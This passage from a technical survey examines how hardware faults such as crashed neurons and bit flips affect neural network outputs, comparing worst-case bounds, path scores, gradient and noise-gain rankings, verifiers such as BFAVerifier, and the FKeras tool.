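For faults in the last hidden layer, there are no layers left to pass through and the product counts as 1.

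El Mhamdi and Guerraoui then compare Fep with the network's spare accuracy. Let $\epsilon'$ be the largest error of the fault-free network, measured against the function it should compute, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest error that its users can accept. The network tolerates the faults if

$$\text{Fep} < \epsilon - \epsilon'$$

A network with only as many neurons as its task requires has no spare accuracy, so it can't lose any of them and still be accurate enough. The condition can hold because most trained networks are larger than necessary.

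The function a classifier should compute is unknown, but the margin can replace the spare accuracy. Each logit has its own Fep, calculated from its output weights. The prediction is safe if the margin is greater than the sum of the two logits' Feps.

### What C must bound

The proof contains a mistake that matters for Byzantine neurons. If a neuron should send $y$ but sends $y + \lambda$, the next layer receives an error of $\lambda$. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui instead write the output error as the weight times the whole transmitted value, $y + \lambda$, and bound that value by $C$. If a healthy sigmoid neuron would send 1 and a faulty one sends $-C$, the deviation is $C + 1$. For $C = 1$, the formula gives only half of the possible error.

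To correct this, $C$ has to be the largest possible deviation from the correct value. The mistake is harmless for crashes, because a crashed neuron's deviation is its missing activation, which is at most 1 for a sigmoid. For a single bit flip in an activation, $C$ is the largest error that the number format allows.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two hidden layers of four neurons each. The largest weight into layer 2 is 0.5, the largest weight into the output is 0.1, and $C$ is 1. If one neuron in layer 2 crashes, the output error is at most 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If one neuron in layer 1 crashes, the error is at most $K$ × 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.2$K$.

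| Crashed neurons | Largest output error, K = 1/4 | Largest output error, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One in layer 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| One in layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One in each layer | 0.1375 | 0.25 |

The last row is slightly less than the sum of the other two because only three healthy neurons remain in layer 2 to pass on the error from layer 1. If the spare accuracy is 0.15, the network with the standard sigmoid tolerates one crash in each layer. With a sigmoid four times as steep ($K$ = 1), the bound doesn't guarantee that the network tolerates even one crash in layer 1.

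The steeper sigmoid also reverses the bound's ranking of the layers. Moving a fault one layer back multiplies the bound by $K \times N \times w_m$, which is 0.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. When this product exceeds 1, the bound ranks earlier layers as more critical. In a layer of 100 sigmoid neurons, a single weight above 0.04 is enough to push the product past 1. In wide networks, the bound will therefore nearly always rank the earliest layers as the most critical, whatever the network has learned.

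### Scoring individual neurons

Fep gives the same value for every neuron in a layer, because it uses only the layer's largest weight. An engineer who wants to protect the two most critical neurons out of four learns nothing from it. The same proof works with the individual weights, though, and then gives each neuron its own score. Starting from the output and working backwards,

$$S_i^{(L)} = |w_i^{(L+1)}|, \qquad S_i^{(l)} = K \sum_j |w_{ji}^{(l+1)}| \, S_j^{(l+1)}$$

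where $w_{ji}^{(l+1)}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ in layer $l$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. The score adds up all the paths from the neuron to the output, and each path counts as the product of the absolute weights along it, times $K$ for every activation function on the way. An error of size $\delta$ in neuron $i$ changes the output by at most $\delta \times S_i$. Calculating all the scores takes one backward sweep through the network.

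Suppose that the four neurons of layer 2 in the example have output weights of 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and that $K$ is 1. Neuron A in layer 1 connects to them with weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, while neuron B has the same weights in reverse order. A scores 0.058 and B scores 0.022, so an error in A can change the output 2.6 times as much as an equal error in B. Fep gives 0.2 for both neurons, and adding up each neuron's outgoing weights gives 0.8 for both, so neither measure distinguishes them.

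The scores also bound the effect of errors in weights. An error of $\delta$ in the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ changes the output by at most $K \times S_j \times \delta$ times the activation of neuron $i$.

Path scores also have the advantage of handling rescaling in ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's function. This rescaling can still make Fep ten times as large if it raises the largest weight in one layer without lowering the largest weight in the next. A neuron's path score times its largest activation stays the same, because the two changes cancel along every path.

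In convolution layers, the two calculations differ greatly. The second convolution layer of VGG-11 has about 1.6 million neurons (128 feature maps of 112 by 112), but an error in one of its inputs reaches only nine positions per map, or 1,152 neurons. Using the full layer size for $N$ would overstate the spread by a factor of about 1,400. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note that convolution should allow less restrictive bounds, but the change they describe concerns the largest weight, which is the same over a single filter position as over the whole layer. Path sums account for missing connections automatically, because each has a weight of zero.

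Path scores still ignore signs. If an error reaches the output along one path with a factor of +0.3 and along another with −0.3, the two contributions may cancel completely, yet the score is 0.6. Gradients account for signs, but they are accurate only for small errors around a particular input.

### Experiments with crashed neurons

Guarantees that hold for the worst set of crashes may be far too strict for ordinary use. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) therefore replaced the largest weight in each layer with the average absolute weight. They present the result as an upper bound on the expected error when neurons crash at random.

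The formula's bound holds for networks with one hidden layer. With more layers, the proof also has to assume that neurons with large incoming weights don't tend to have large outgoing ones. Suppose a network has two layers of two ReLU neurons. In layer 2, the first neuron has incoming weights of 1 and 1 and an output weight of 1, while all the second neuron's weights are 0. If both neurons in layer 1 output 1, losing either changes the network's output by 1. The average weight is 0.5 both between the layers and at the output, so the formula gives 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, half the actual error. Averaging the path scores over the layer gives the correct value of 1. It is therefore better to treat the formula as an estimate than as a guarantee.

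El Mhamdi and colleagues first tested the formula on random networks with four layers of four neurons, small enough to try every combination of crashes. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, and varied the steepness of the activation function. With ReLU, the output error grew as $K^4$, as the formula predicts for four layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a ReLU with slope $K$ multiplies positive inputs by $K$, so four layers multiply the entire output, including the error, by $K^4$, apart from the effect of the biases. In a classifier, the margins would grow by the same factor, so the predictions would be no more fragile.

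With sigmoids, the error followed the formula only when $K$ was well below 1. At higher values of $K$, the error levelled off because a steep sigmoid is almost flat outside a narrow range of inputs, so most changes to its input barely affect its output.

The experiments also confirmed that the effect of a layer's position on the output error can reverse. Crashes further from the output caused smaller errors when $K$ was below 1 and larger ones when it was above 1. (The paper's introduction recommends shallow networks for small $K$ and deep ones for large $K$, which is the opposite of what this result suggests.) By the formula, the reversal should occur where $K \times N \times w$ equals 1, which is at a $K$ of roughly 0.06 with four neurons per layer and an average absolute weight of about 4. Flat stretches of the sigmoid and cancellation between positive and negative weights probably explain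 why it occurred at a much higher $K$.

For ReLU networks, El Mhamdi and colleagues found that the most damaging set of crashes caused an error about two orders of magnitude larger on the worst input than on average over all inputs. Someone who planned for the worst input could therefore overestimate the typical error a hundredfold, even if they knew exactly which neurons would fail. With sigmoids, the worst and average errors were close together.

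The second set of tests used small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Some had three layers of eight neurons. Others had a single layer of 48 and were trained with dropout at rates from 0 to 0.3. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Testing every combination of up to five crashed neurons out of 48 on 60,000 images took about 10¹¹ runs and two months of computing.

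The networks with more dropout had smaller errors after crashes, and the estimate ranked them correctly. According to the estimate, the three networks with dropout could lose three neurons and keep the average error at or below 0.15, but the one without dropout could not. The measured errors stayed below the estimate, and the gap widened as the dropout rate rose, so the estimate was least accurate for the most robust networks. These results are encouraging, but the networks with dropout had only one hidden layer, so they couldn't be used to test the product over layers, where the formula is most likely to go wrong.

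### Why the bound grows loose with depth

Fep is calculated as if, at every layer, every weight were as large as the largest one, all the errors arriving at a neuron had the same sign, and every activation function operated at its steepest point. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the bound tight because all of this can be true for some network and input. These conditions are very unlikely to hold in even one layer of a trained network. Because the overestimates multiply from layer to layer, a modest one in each layer becomes a very large one at the output.

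A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose each layer has 100 neurons, no activation function, and random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The largest of the 10,000 weights in a layer will be about 0.4, and the average absolute weight about 0.08.

| Method | Growth of the error per layer | Growth over ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer size times largest weight, as in Fep | about 40 | about 10¹⁶ |
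| Sums of absolute weights, as in path scores | about 8 | about 10⁹ |
| Spectral norm | about 2 | about 1,000 |
| Typical error in such a network | about 1 | about 1 |

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer's weights can multiply the length of an error vector. It accounts for cancellation within a layer, which makes it far less pessimistic here. Multiplying the layers' norms still assumes that each layer produces the pattern of errors that the next layer magnifies most. Trained weights aren't random, so the numbers for a real network will differ. But all three bounds grow exponentially with depth unless the weights are unusually small.

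A margin is often no larger than 5 or 10. The bound may well be below that for a network with two or three layers, in which case the fault is harmless. For a deep network, the bound is usually far above any margin and can't be used to rule out harm.

### Random errors instead of worst cases

In *Sensitivity of Feedforward Neural Networks to Weight Errors* (1990), Stevenson, Winter and Widrow studied this problem statistically for networks of threshold units, which output only +1 or −1. To find how precise the weights in analog or digital hardware had to be, they derived an approximate probability that an output is wrong after all the weights change by a small random percentage. The probability rose with the size of the change and the number of layers, but hardly depended on the width of the layers once they had about 100 neurons. Each layer's width is a factor in Fep because Fep covers the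 worst case, in which all the errors add up instead of partly cancelling as random errors do.

Piché extended this approach in *The Selection of Weight Accuracies for Madalines* (1995), which also covers smooth activation functions and compares the variance of the output error with that of the output. Other researchers in the 1990s studied crashes. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui cite a 1992 paper by Neti, Schneider and Young as the only earlier attempt to build fault tolerance into the training objective. That paper considered the loss of only one neuron at a time.

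The same group in Lausanne later returned to the statistical approach. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) assume that each neuron in a layer crashes independently with a small probability $p$. They prove that calculating the expected error to within a fixed accuracy is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. They instead approximate the error for wide layers in which neighbouring neurons compute similar things. As such a layer gets wider, it approaches a continuous function, and the influence of any one neuron shrinks towards zero.

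If each neuron has little influence, a linear approximation is enough. Losing neuron $i$ changes the output by about $-a_i g_i$, where $a_i$ is its activation and $g_i$ is the gradient of the output with respect to it. The mean and variance of the output error are then

$$\text{mean} \approx -p \sum_i a_i g_i, \qquad \text{variance} \approx p \sum_i (a_i g_i)^2$$

The mean doesn't depend on the width of the layer, but the variance is inversely proportional to it. Suppose the output is the average of 500 neurons that all send 1, and each crashes with probability $p = 0.001$. The output falls by 0.001 on average, with a variance of 0.000002. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the probability that the output falls by more than 0.01. The true probability is about 1 in 70,000, because a fall that large requires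 at least six crashes. If the output depended on just one of the 500 neurons, the mean would be the same but the variance would be 500 times as large.

To test the theory, El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained small sigmoid networks with ten different dropout rates and tried to sort them by rate. Sorting by the calculated variance put 3.6% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 25% to 32% for bounds based on spectral norms and 41% for the calculated mean. Sorting by the error measured after actual crashes got 5.6% wrong. The calculated variance did slightly better than the measured error partly because the target was the dropout rate, which is only a stand-in for fault tolerance. The test used a crash probability of 0.05, at least 50 times as high as the theory assumes, so the result suggests that the variance is useful for ranking networks even outside the conditions of the proof.

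The proof doesn't cover ReLU, because a linear approximation can fail at the corner where the function starts to rise from zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues nevertheless report that the formula correctly predicted the size of the error in VGG-16, which uses ReLU. The restriction to crashes is more serious, because a flip in a high exponent bit changes a value far too much for a linear approximation to hold.

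### Certificates against changes in the weights

A weight-perturbation certificate guarantees that a network keeps its prediction on a given input as long as its weights stay within certain limits. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues) presents a method for calculating these limits and connects it to quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer bits. Rounding shifts every weight slightly, and if the shifts stay within the limits, the certificate shows in advance that the prediction won't change.

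Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derived a simpler bound that closely resembles Fep. Suppose that every weight in layer $n$ may change by up to $\epsilon$, and that the activation function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The margin between classes $a$ and $b$ then shrinks by at most

$$\epsilon \times \sum_i |z_i| \times \prod_{k} R_k \times \sum_i |w_{ai} - w_{bi}|$$

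The $z_i$ are the activations that enter layer $n$ in a fault-free run. $R_k$ is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in layer $k$, and the product covers the hidden layers after layer $n$. The last term compares the output weights of the two classes. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the activations add up to 20, the only later hidden layer has an $R_k$ of 3, and the last term is 2, then the margin can shrink by at most 1.2.

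This improves on Fep in two ways. First, $R_k$ replaces the layer size times the largest weight, so a single large weight is no longer counted once for every neuron in the layer. Second, subtracting one class's output weights from the other's accounts for errors that move both logits together. If a neuron feeds both logits with a weight of 0.5, an error in it leaves the margin unchanged, but bounding the logits separately would count the error twice.

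The bound suits rounding better than bit flips because it allows every weight in the layer to change at once. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight with a step of 1/64 changes that one weight by 2, and setting $\epsilon$ to 2 for the whole layer would make the bound too loose to be useful. For a bit flip, the path score of the affected neuron is a better guide.

Interval methods can treat one weight differently from the rest. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses intervals for a different purpose, to find out how far a network could change if some of its training data were different. It replaces each weight with an interval, pushes a fixed input through the network, and calculates the lowest and highest value that every neuron could have at each layer. For a bit flip, only the faulty weight needs an interval. With the step above, one flip can take an 8-bit weight of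 0.5 as low as −1.5 or as high as 1.5, so the interval runs between those two values. The result is safe but pessimistic, because the interval also contains many numbers that no single flip can produce.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built a verifier, BFAVerifier, that reduces this pessimism. They studied attackers who deliberately flip bits in memory, but the proof is equally valid for accidental flips. By default, the verifier assumes that one weight or bias is faulty. It puts the flips that raise the parameter's value into one interval and those that lower it into another. If the proof fails, it splits the intervals and tries again. It also bounds each neuron above and below by linear expressions of earlier neurons. These expressions keep the signs of the weights, so errors can partly cancel, which path sums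 and plain intervals don't allow.

If this method finds no proof, the verifier translates the question into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A standard solver can then answer the question exactly, if it finishes in time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first stage on 28 digit classifiers with weights of 4 or 8 bits. The largest classifier had 5,120 hidden neurons and six million parameters. They sampled 100 weights and up to 100 biases from each layer. For a fixed input and one flipped bit, the verifier proved about 99% of the sampled parameters harmless. It still proved about 95% harmless when they allowed small changes to the image and up to four flips in the same parameter. For the 8-bit networks, this took 15 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 488 hours when they verified every possible flip separately.

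These results are much stronger than Fep could give for networks of this size, and they identify individual parameters that need no protection. The remaining 1% to 5% may also be safe, since a proof can fail just because the limits were too loose. All the networks were fully connected, with at most six hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues expect less precise results for convolutional networks, because a shared weight enters many sums and the approximations accumulate. They leave 32-bit floating point for future work. Since almost any network that uses it has some damaging flips, they suggest looking for those by testing instead.

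Exact answers are much harder to obtain when many weights are uncertain at once, as in analog chips. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied whether any combination of weights within given intervals can put a network's output in an unsafe region. Even for networks without activation functions, this problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The same networks are easy to check if the weights are exact and only the input is uncertain.

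Bounding the output error is harder when the weights are uncertain, because each uncertain weight multiplies an uncertain activation, whereas a fixed weight would keep the expression linear. Further layers multiply in more unknowns. Wurm proves that narrower intervals don't help, and that no compact mixed-integer linear program can represent the problem unless two problem classes that most theorists believe are different are in fact the same. BFAVerifier avoids this obstacle because a stored weight with a few flipped bits has only a limited number of possible values. Wurm's proof also requires many uncertain weights, some of them used in more than one place, as in convolution layers. It is still unknown how hard the problem is when a single weight can vary continuously.

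## Ranking neurons and weights by gradient and relevance

Unlike path scores, gradients account for signs, so they show the net effect of a small error for a particular image. They work less well for large errors, which cause most of the damage in some number formats.

### The first-order estimate

Suppose a fault changes a weight or an activation by $\delta$. The loss $L$ is the number that training tries to reduce. For a classifier, it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the faulty value, then

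$$\Delta L \approx g \times \delta$$

With a gradient of 0.01 and an error of 0.5, the loss should rise by about 0.005.

Mahmoud and colleagues turn this into a score for feature maps. They take the absolute value of each neuron's gradient, then average over the neurons in the map and over many images. Without the absolute value, a gradient of +0.3 on one image and −0.3 on another would average to zero, even though any error in that neuron would harm the network's output on one of the two images. They leave out $\delta$, in effect assuming that errors are equally large in every map. The score agreed with fault injection results better than the other injection-free scores they tried.

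A first-order estimate of the change in loss can be far too low even if the network responds linearly to a fault. For example, a classifier with two classes and a margin of 7 has a loss of about 0.0009. A fault that lowers the margin by 8 changes the prediction and raises the loss to 1.3. The first-order estimate of the increase is only 0.007, about 180 times too low, because the loss is almost flat at large margins. Scores based on the loss therefore give most weight to the images that the network classified with low confidence before the fault.

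### The second-order term

Adding the curvature $h$, the rate at which the gradient itself changes, gives a better approximation:

$$\Delta L \approx g\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\delta^2$$

The earlier example used an 8-bit weight of 0.5 with a step of 1/64. If its gradient is 0.01 and its curvature is 0.5, flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by 0.016, which makes the first term 0.00016 and the second 0.00006. Flipping the top bit changes the weight by −2, which makes the first term −0.02 and the second +1. This flip would appear to improve the network slightly if only the gradient were used.

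Curvature is especially important for the weights of a trained network. Training adjusts the weights until their average gradient over the training images is close to zero, so the first term is little help in estimating the change in the average loss.

When a single weight is wrong, the second-order term depends only on that weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If several weights are wrong at once, it also depends on the off-diagonal entries, which describe how pairs of weights interact. If every weight in a layer has an independent random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected rise in the loss, to second order, is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the trace of the layer's Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries).

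### Noise gain

In *Analytical Guarantees on Numerical Precision of Deep Neural Networks*, Sakr, Kim and Shanbhag (2017) studied how few bits a network needs for its numbers. They treated the small error that rounding puts into every value as random noise. Their bound uses gradients of the margins, which avoids the problem with the flat loss.

Let $m_i$ be the margin between the predicted class $\hat{y}$ and a rival class $i$. Add an independent random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to each neuron $a$ in a set $A$. To first order, the margin changes by the sum of the errors, each multiplied by the gradient $\partial m_i / \partial a$. The variances of independent errors add up, so the variance of this change is

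$$\sigma^2 \sum_{a \in A} \Big(\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial a}\Big)^2$$

The rival can win only if the change is at least as large as the margin. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most the variance divided by $m_i^2$. Adding up the rivals and averaging over images gives

$$p \le \sigma^2 \; \mathbb{E}\Bigg[\sum_{i \ne \hat{y}} \frac{\sum_{a \in A} (\partial m_i / \partial a)^2}{m_i^2}\Bigg]$$

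where $p$ is the probability of a changed prediction. The average $\mathbb{E}[\ldots]$ is the noise gain of the set. Mahmoud and colleagues applied the formula to hardware faults by letting $A$ be the neurons of one feature map.

Suppose there is one neuron and one rival class, with a margin of 1.0 and a gradient of 0.2. The noise gain is 0.2² / 1.0² = 0.04, so noise with a variance of 1 changes the prediction in at most 4% of cases. In a linear model, the predicted class changes when the error reaches 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.0.

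How accurate the bound is depends on the kind of noise. An error of 5 is five standard deviations here, and normally distributed noise goes that far in the harmful direction only about three times in ten million. The bound is then more than 100,000 times too high. But suppose the error is usually zero, and is +5 or −5 with a probability of 2% each. The variance is still 1, but the prediction now changes in 2% of cases, which is half the bound. Bit flips are more like this second case, since they are rare and sometimes large.

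The remaining factor of two arises because Chebyshev's inequality bounds errors in both directions, although only errors in one direction favor the rival. *Per-Tensor Fixed-Point Quantization of the Back-Propagation Algorithm* (2018) includes a factor of one half, which is correct for symmetric noise. Mahmoud and colleagues omit it, which doesn't affect a ranking.

An earlier paper, *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016), derives a bound of the same form for a linear classifier. In a linear classifier, the gradient gives the exact effect of an input error of any size. In a deep network, the gradient only approximates that effect, so the bound can fail if the noise is large.

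The formula adds up the squared gradients of all the neurons in a map because rounding affects all of them, whereas a particle strike may corrupt only one. A 224 by 224 map therefore has 256 times the noise gain of a 14 by 14 map with the same average squared gradient. To estimate the effect of one hardware fault somewhere in the map, we should divide the sum by the number of neurons. Otherwise, multiplying the result by the probability that a fault originates in the map counts the map's size twice.

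The squared margin in the denominator is also a problem, because a few images with tiny margins can dominate the average. With a gradient of 0.2 and unit variance, an image with a margin of 0.01 contributes 400. If the other 99 images have margins of 1.0, the average is about 4, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Capping each image's contribution at 1 reduces the bound to about 0.05 and keeps it valid, since no image can have a probability above 1.

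Noise gain is also slower to compute than the loss gradient because it takes a separate backward pass for each rival class, or 999 passes per image when there are 1,000 classes. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 53 convolution layers, Mahmoud and colleagues needed 15.4 hours for the noise gain and 2.5 hours for the loss gradient, compared with 35.5 hours for injection. Their noise-gain program could process only one image at a time, so one that handled several at once would probably narrow the gap with the loss gradient.

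### Faults that replace a value

The derivation assumes that the error is independent of the neuron's correct value. That is false if a fault replaces the value. For instance, if a neuron should send 3 and sends 0, the error is −3. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a modified gain, in which each squared gradient is multiplied by the square of the activation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\sum_{i \ne \hat{y}} \frac{\sum_{a \in A} a^2\,(\partial m_i / \partial a)^2}{m_i^2}\Bigg]$$

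If the neuron in the example has an activation of 3, its modified gain is 9 × 0.04 = 0.36.

This correction is right for errors proportional to the activation, such as that of a crashed neuron, whose error is exactly $-a$. The same product of activation and gradient appears in the variance formula for random crashes in the work of El-Mhamdi and colleagues. The correction is less suitable for the fault that Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to model, which replaces the activation with a random number between $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the largest activation observed in the map. The mean squared error of this fault is $M^2/3 + a^2$. If $M$ is 6 and the neuron's activation is 0, the mean squared error is 12, but the modified gain is zero. Multiplying each squared gradient by $M^2/3 + a^2$ would fit this fault better.

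### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Researchers developed layer-wise relevance propagation to explain predictions, for example by showing which pixels led a network to recognise a dog. The calculation starts with the logit of the predicted class, which is the output's relevance. It then works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions. In its basic form,

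$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\, w_{kj}}{z_k}\; R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{kj}$ is its weight into neuron $k$ of the next layer, and $z_k$ is neuron $k$'s weighted sum, including the bias. Suppose neuron $k$ has a relevance of 9 and two inputs that contribute 4 and 2 to its sum. With no bias, they receive relevances of 6 and 3. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 5 and −4, the sum is 1 and the relevances are 45 and −36. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately.

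In *Accurate Neuron Resilience Prediction for a Flexible Reliability Management in Neural Network Accelerators* (2018), Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid used relevance to predict which neurons tolerate faults, since a network can cope with a wrong value from a neuron that contributes little. They simulated hardware faults in networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and the larger ones of the ILSVRC benchmark, and protected neurons according to the predictions. They report that their method was significantly more accurate than earlier ones and easier to interpret. They also used the predictions to trade reliability against efficiency in an accelerator. Protecting neurons according to a ranking is a sensible test because it measures how useful the ranking is to an engineer, although the result depends on which faults the simulation includes.

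The same group moved from neurons to feature maps in a 2019 paper on optimising networks to resist bit flips. Mahmoud and colleagues describe its aim as redistributing error across the network, whereas their own method duplicates the most vulnerable feature maps.

Relevance is more closely related to the gradient than it appears. In a ReLU network, an active neuron's weighted sum equals its activation, and an inactive neuron has no relevance. Dividing both sides of the basic rule by $a_j$ therefore produces the chain rule for gradients, so relevance is equal to

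$$R_j = a_j \times \frac{\partial z_{\hat{y}}}{\partial a_j}$$

with $z_{\hat{y}}$ as the logit of the predicted class. This is the first-order estimate of how far the logit would fall if the neuron's output dropped to zero. Basic relevance is thus a good score for dead neurons, but it can rank neurons wrongly for other faults.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 0.1 |
| Gradient of the logit | 0.1 | 2 |
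| Relevance | 1 | 0.2 |
| Change in the logit if the output drops to zero | −1 | −0.2 |
| Change in the logit if the output rises by 2 | +0.2 | +4 |

A is more critical if the neurons die, while B is far more sensitive to an added error. The variants that treat positive and negative contributions separately don't reduce to this product, but they also measure how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer. A silent neuron contributes nothing, yet a fault that makes it output 5 may raise another class's logit enough to change the prediction. In *DeepVigor+*, Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024) raise the related objection that relevance expresses how much a neuron matters to the output, not the probability that a fault in it causes a misclassification.

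### Errors outside the linear range

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is −3, so ReLU outputs zero. Slightly changing the sum or any incoming weight has no effect on the output, so their gradients are zero. Their second derivatives are also zero, so adding the second-order term doesn't change the estimate. But an error of +5 raises the sum to 2, and the next layer receives 2 instead of 0.

Mahmoud and colleagues interpret a zero gradient as a sign that a feature map is very stable. This holds only for errors too small to activate neurons in that map or in later layers. Averaging over many images helps, since few neurons are inactive on all of them. But if a neuron is active on only 1% of images, the average gradient of its weighted sum will be small, even though a large error might do harm on every image. The same caution applies to DeepVigor+, which uses zero gradients as a shortcut.

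A gradient can also overestimate the effect of an error. If the sum entering a ReLU is 1 and the error is −5, a linear approximation predicts that the activation falls by 5, but it falls by only 1 because ReLU outputs zero for negative sums.

The mismatch is greatest in 32-bit floating point, where one bit flip can cause an error of 10³⁸. Any weight with a gradient above zero then has an enormous predicted effect, and it makes no difference which of two weights has the larger gradient.

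In *Estimating Vulnerability of All Model Parameters in DNN*, Zhang, Itsuji and colleagues studied ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, using CIFAR-10 images. Almost all the damage came from flips that changed an exponent bit from 0 to 1, which at least double a weight. Of the other flips, 99.9996% left the accuracy unchanged. The flips small enough for a gradient to describe were therefore nearly always harmless, which severely limits the use of gradients for finding the damaging ones. However, they measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest logits. This is lenient with only ten classes, so some of the flips counted as harmless may have changed the top prediction.

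They also tried to predict each parameter's vulnerability from its gradient alone, using a random forest. The R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was between −3.1 and −5.8. Adding three other features, including the parameter's size, made R-squared positive in every test on this network. The negative values show that the gradient can't predict the amount of damage. The gradient might still rank weights well, since R-squared can be low even when the predicted order is right. Oddly, the result was worst with the most training data, which suggests that the random forest itself was a poor fit.

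### Keeping the errors small

The case for gradients is much stronger in number formats with a limited range. With a step of 1/64, a bit flip changes an 8-bit value by at most 2. In the noise-gain example, where the class changes at an error of 5, a linear model would correctly classify every flip in such an activation as harmless. The bound is less informative, because the mean squared error over the eight possible flips is 0.67, which only limits changed predictions to up to 2.7% of cases.

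Clipping similarly limits the size of floating-point errors. If a chip limits each activation to the range seen in fault-free runs, an error of 10³⁸ shrinks to a few units. The 2018 version of the noise gain assumes activations clipped at 2 and weights between −1 and 1. However, clipping adds another flat region to the activation function, so a neuron at the upper limit has zero gradient with respect to its sum, even though a large negative error can still lower its output.

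A finite-step score uses the size of an actual error instead of assuming a tiny one. *HASHTAG* (2021), a method for detecting tampered weights, models sign reversals. Reversing the sign of a weight $p$ changes it by $-2p$, so the first-order change in the loss is $-2p \times g$, where $g$ is the gradient. The method scores each layer by averaging its five highest weight scores, because deliberately chosen flips do far more damage than random ones.

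In floating point, flipping the sign bit reverses the sign of a weight. In an 8-bit integer format, reversing the sign can be a poor approximation of flipping the top bit. For a weight of 0.05, reversing the sign changes the weight by 0.1, while flipping the top bit changes it by 2. It would be better to calculate the change for each bit and insert it into the second-order formula, which needs no extra runs once the gradient and curvature are available. This would still miss inactive neurons that a large error could activate. Finding them requires running at least part of the network with the error added, and the method is then no longer analytical.

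### FKeras

Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) apply several of these ideas in *FKeras*, a tool that ranks the bits of small, low-precision networks. They developed it with particle physics in mind, and their main example is ECON-T, a chip that compresses sensor data at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where it receives about 1,000 times as much radiation as it would in space. Its network has two layers and about 2,000 weights of 6 bits each. An activation lasts for one clock cycle, but a flipped bit in a weight can affect billions of results because the chip reloads its weights only every four hours. The existing design keeps three copies of each weight, and Weng and colleagues wanted to know whether protecting only some of the bits would be enough.

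The full Hessian of a network with 10 million weights would have 10¹⁴ entries, which is far too many to store. FKeras instead uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until it points in the direction of greatest curvature. Each multiplication costs about as much as an extra pass or two through the network and doesn't require the matrix itself. The result is an eigenvector $v_i$, a direction in the space of all weights, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the curvature in that direction. With the top $k$ of these and the vector of weights $\theta$, the scores are

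$$H' = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot \theta)\,v_i$$

With all the eigenvectors included, the FKeras score equals the Hessian times the weights, which differs from the second-order term in the Taylor expansion. A weight's score therefore depends on its own value and on those of the other weights. Suppose two weights of 0.1 and 1 don't interact and have curvatures of 2 and 0.5. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.5. But if flipping the same bit changes either weight by 1, the second-order terms are 1 and 0.25, which is the opposite order. The score is therefore a heuristic, and its usefulness depends on how well it works in practice. FKeras also estimates the trace for each layer, which can be interpreted more directly as the expected harm from random errors.

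Weng and colleagues checked the rankings by flipping every weight bit, one at a time, in four networks. For three versions of ECON-T, they measured how much worse the network reconstructed its input. For the fourth network, which classified CIFAR-10 images, they counted wrong predictions. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Network | All bits, by bit position only | All bits, gradient | All bits, Hessian | Top bits only, storage order | Top bits only, gradient | Top bits only, Hessian |
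|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECON-T small | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| ECON-T medium | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| ECON-T large | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

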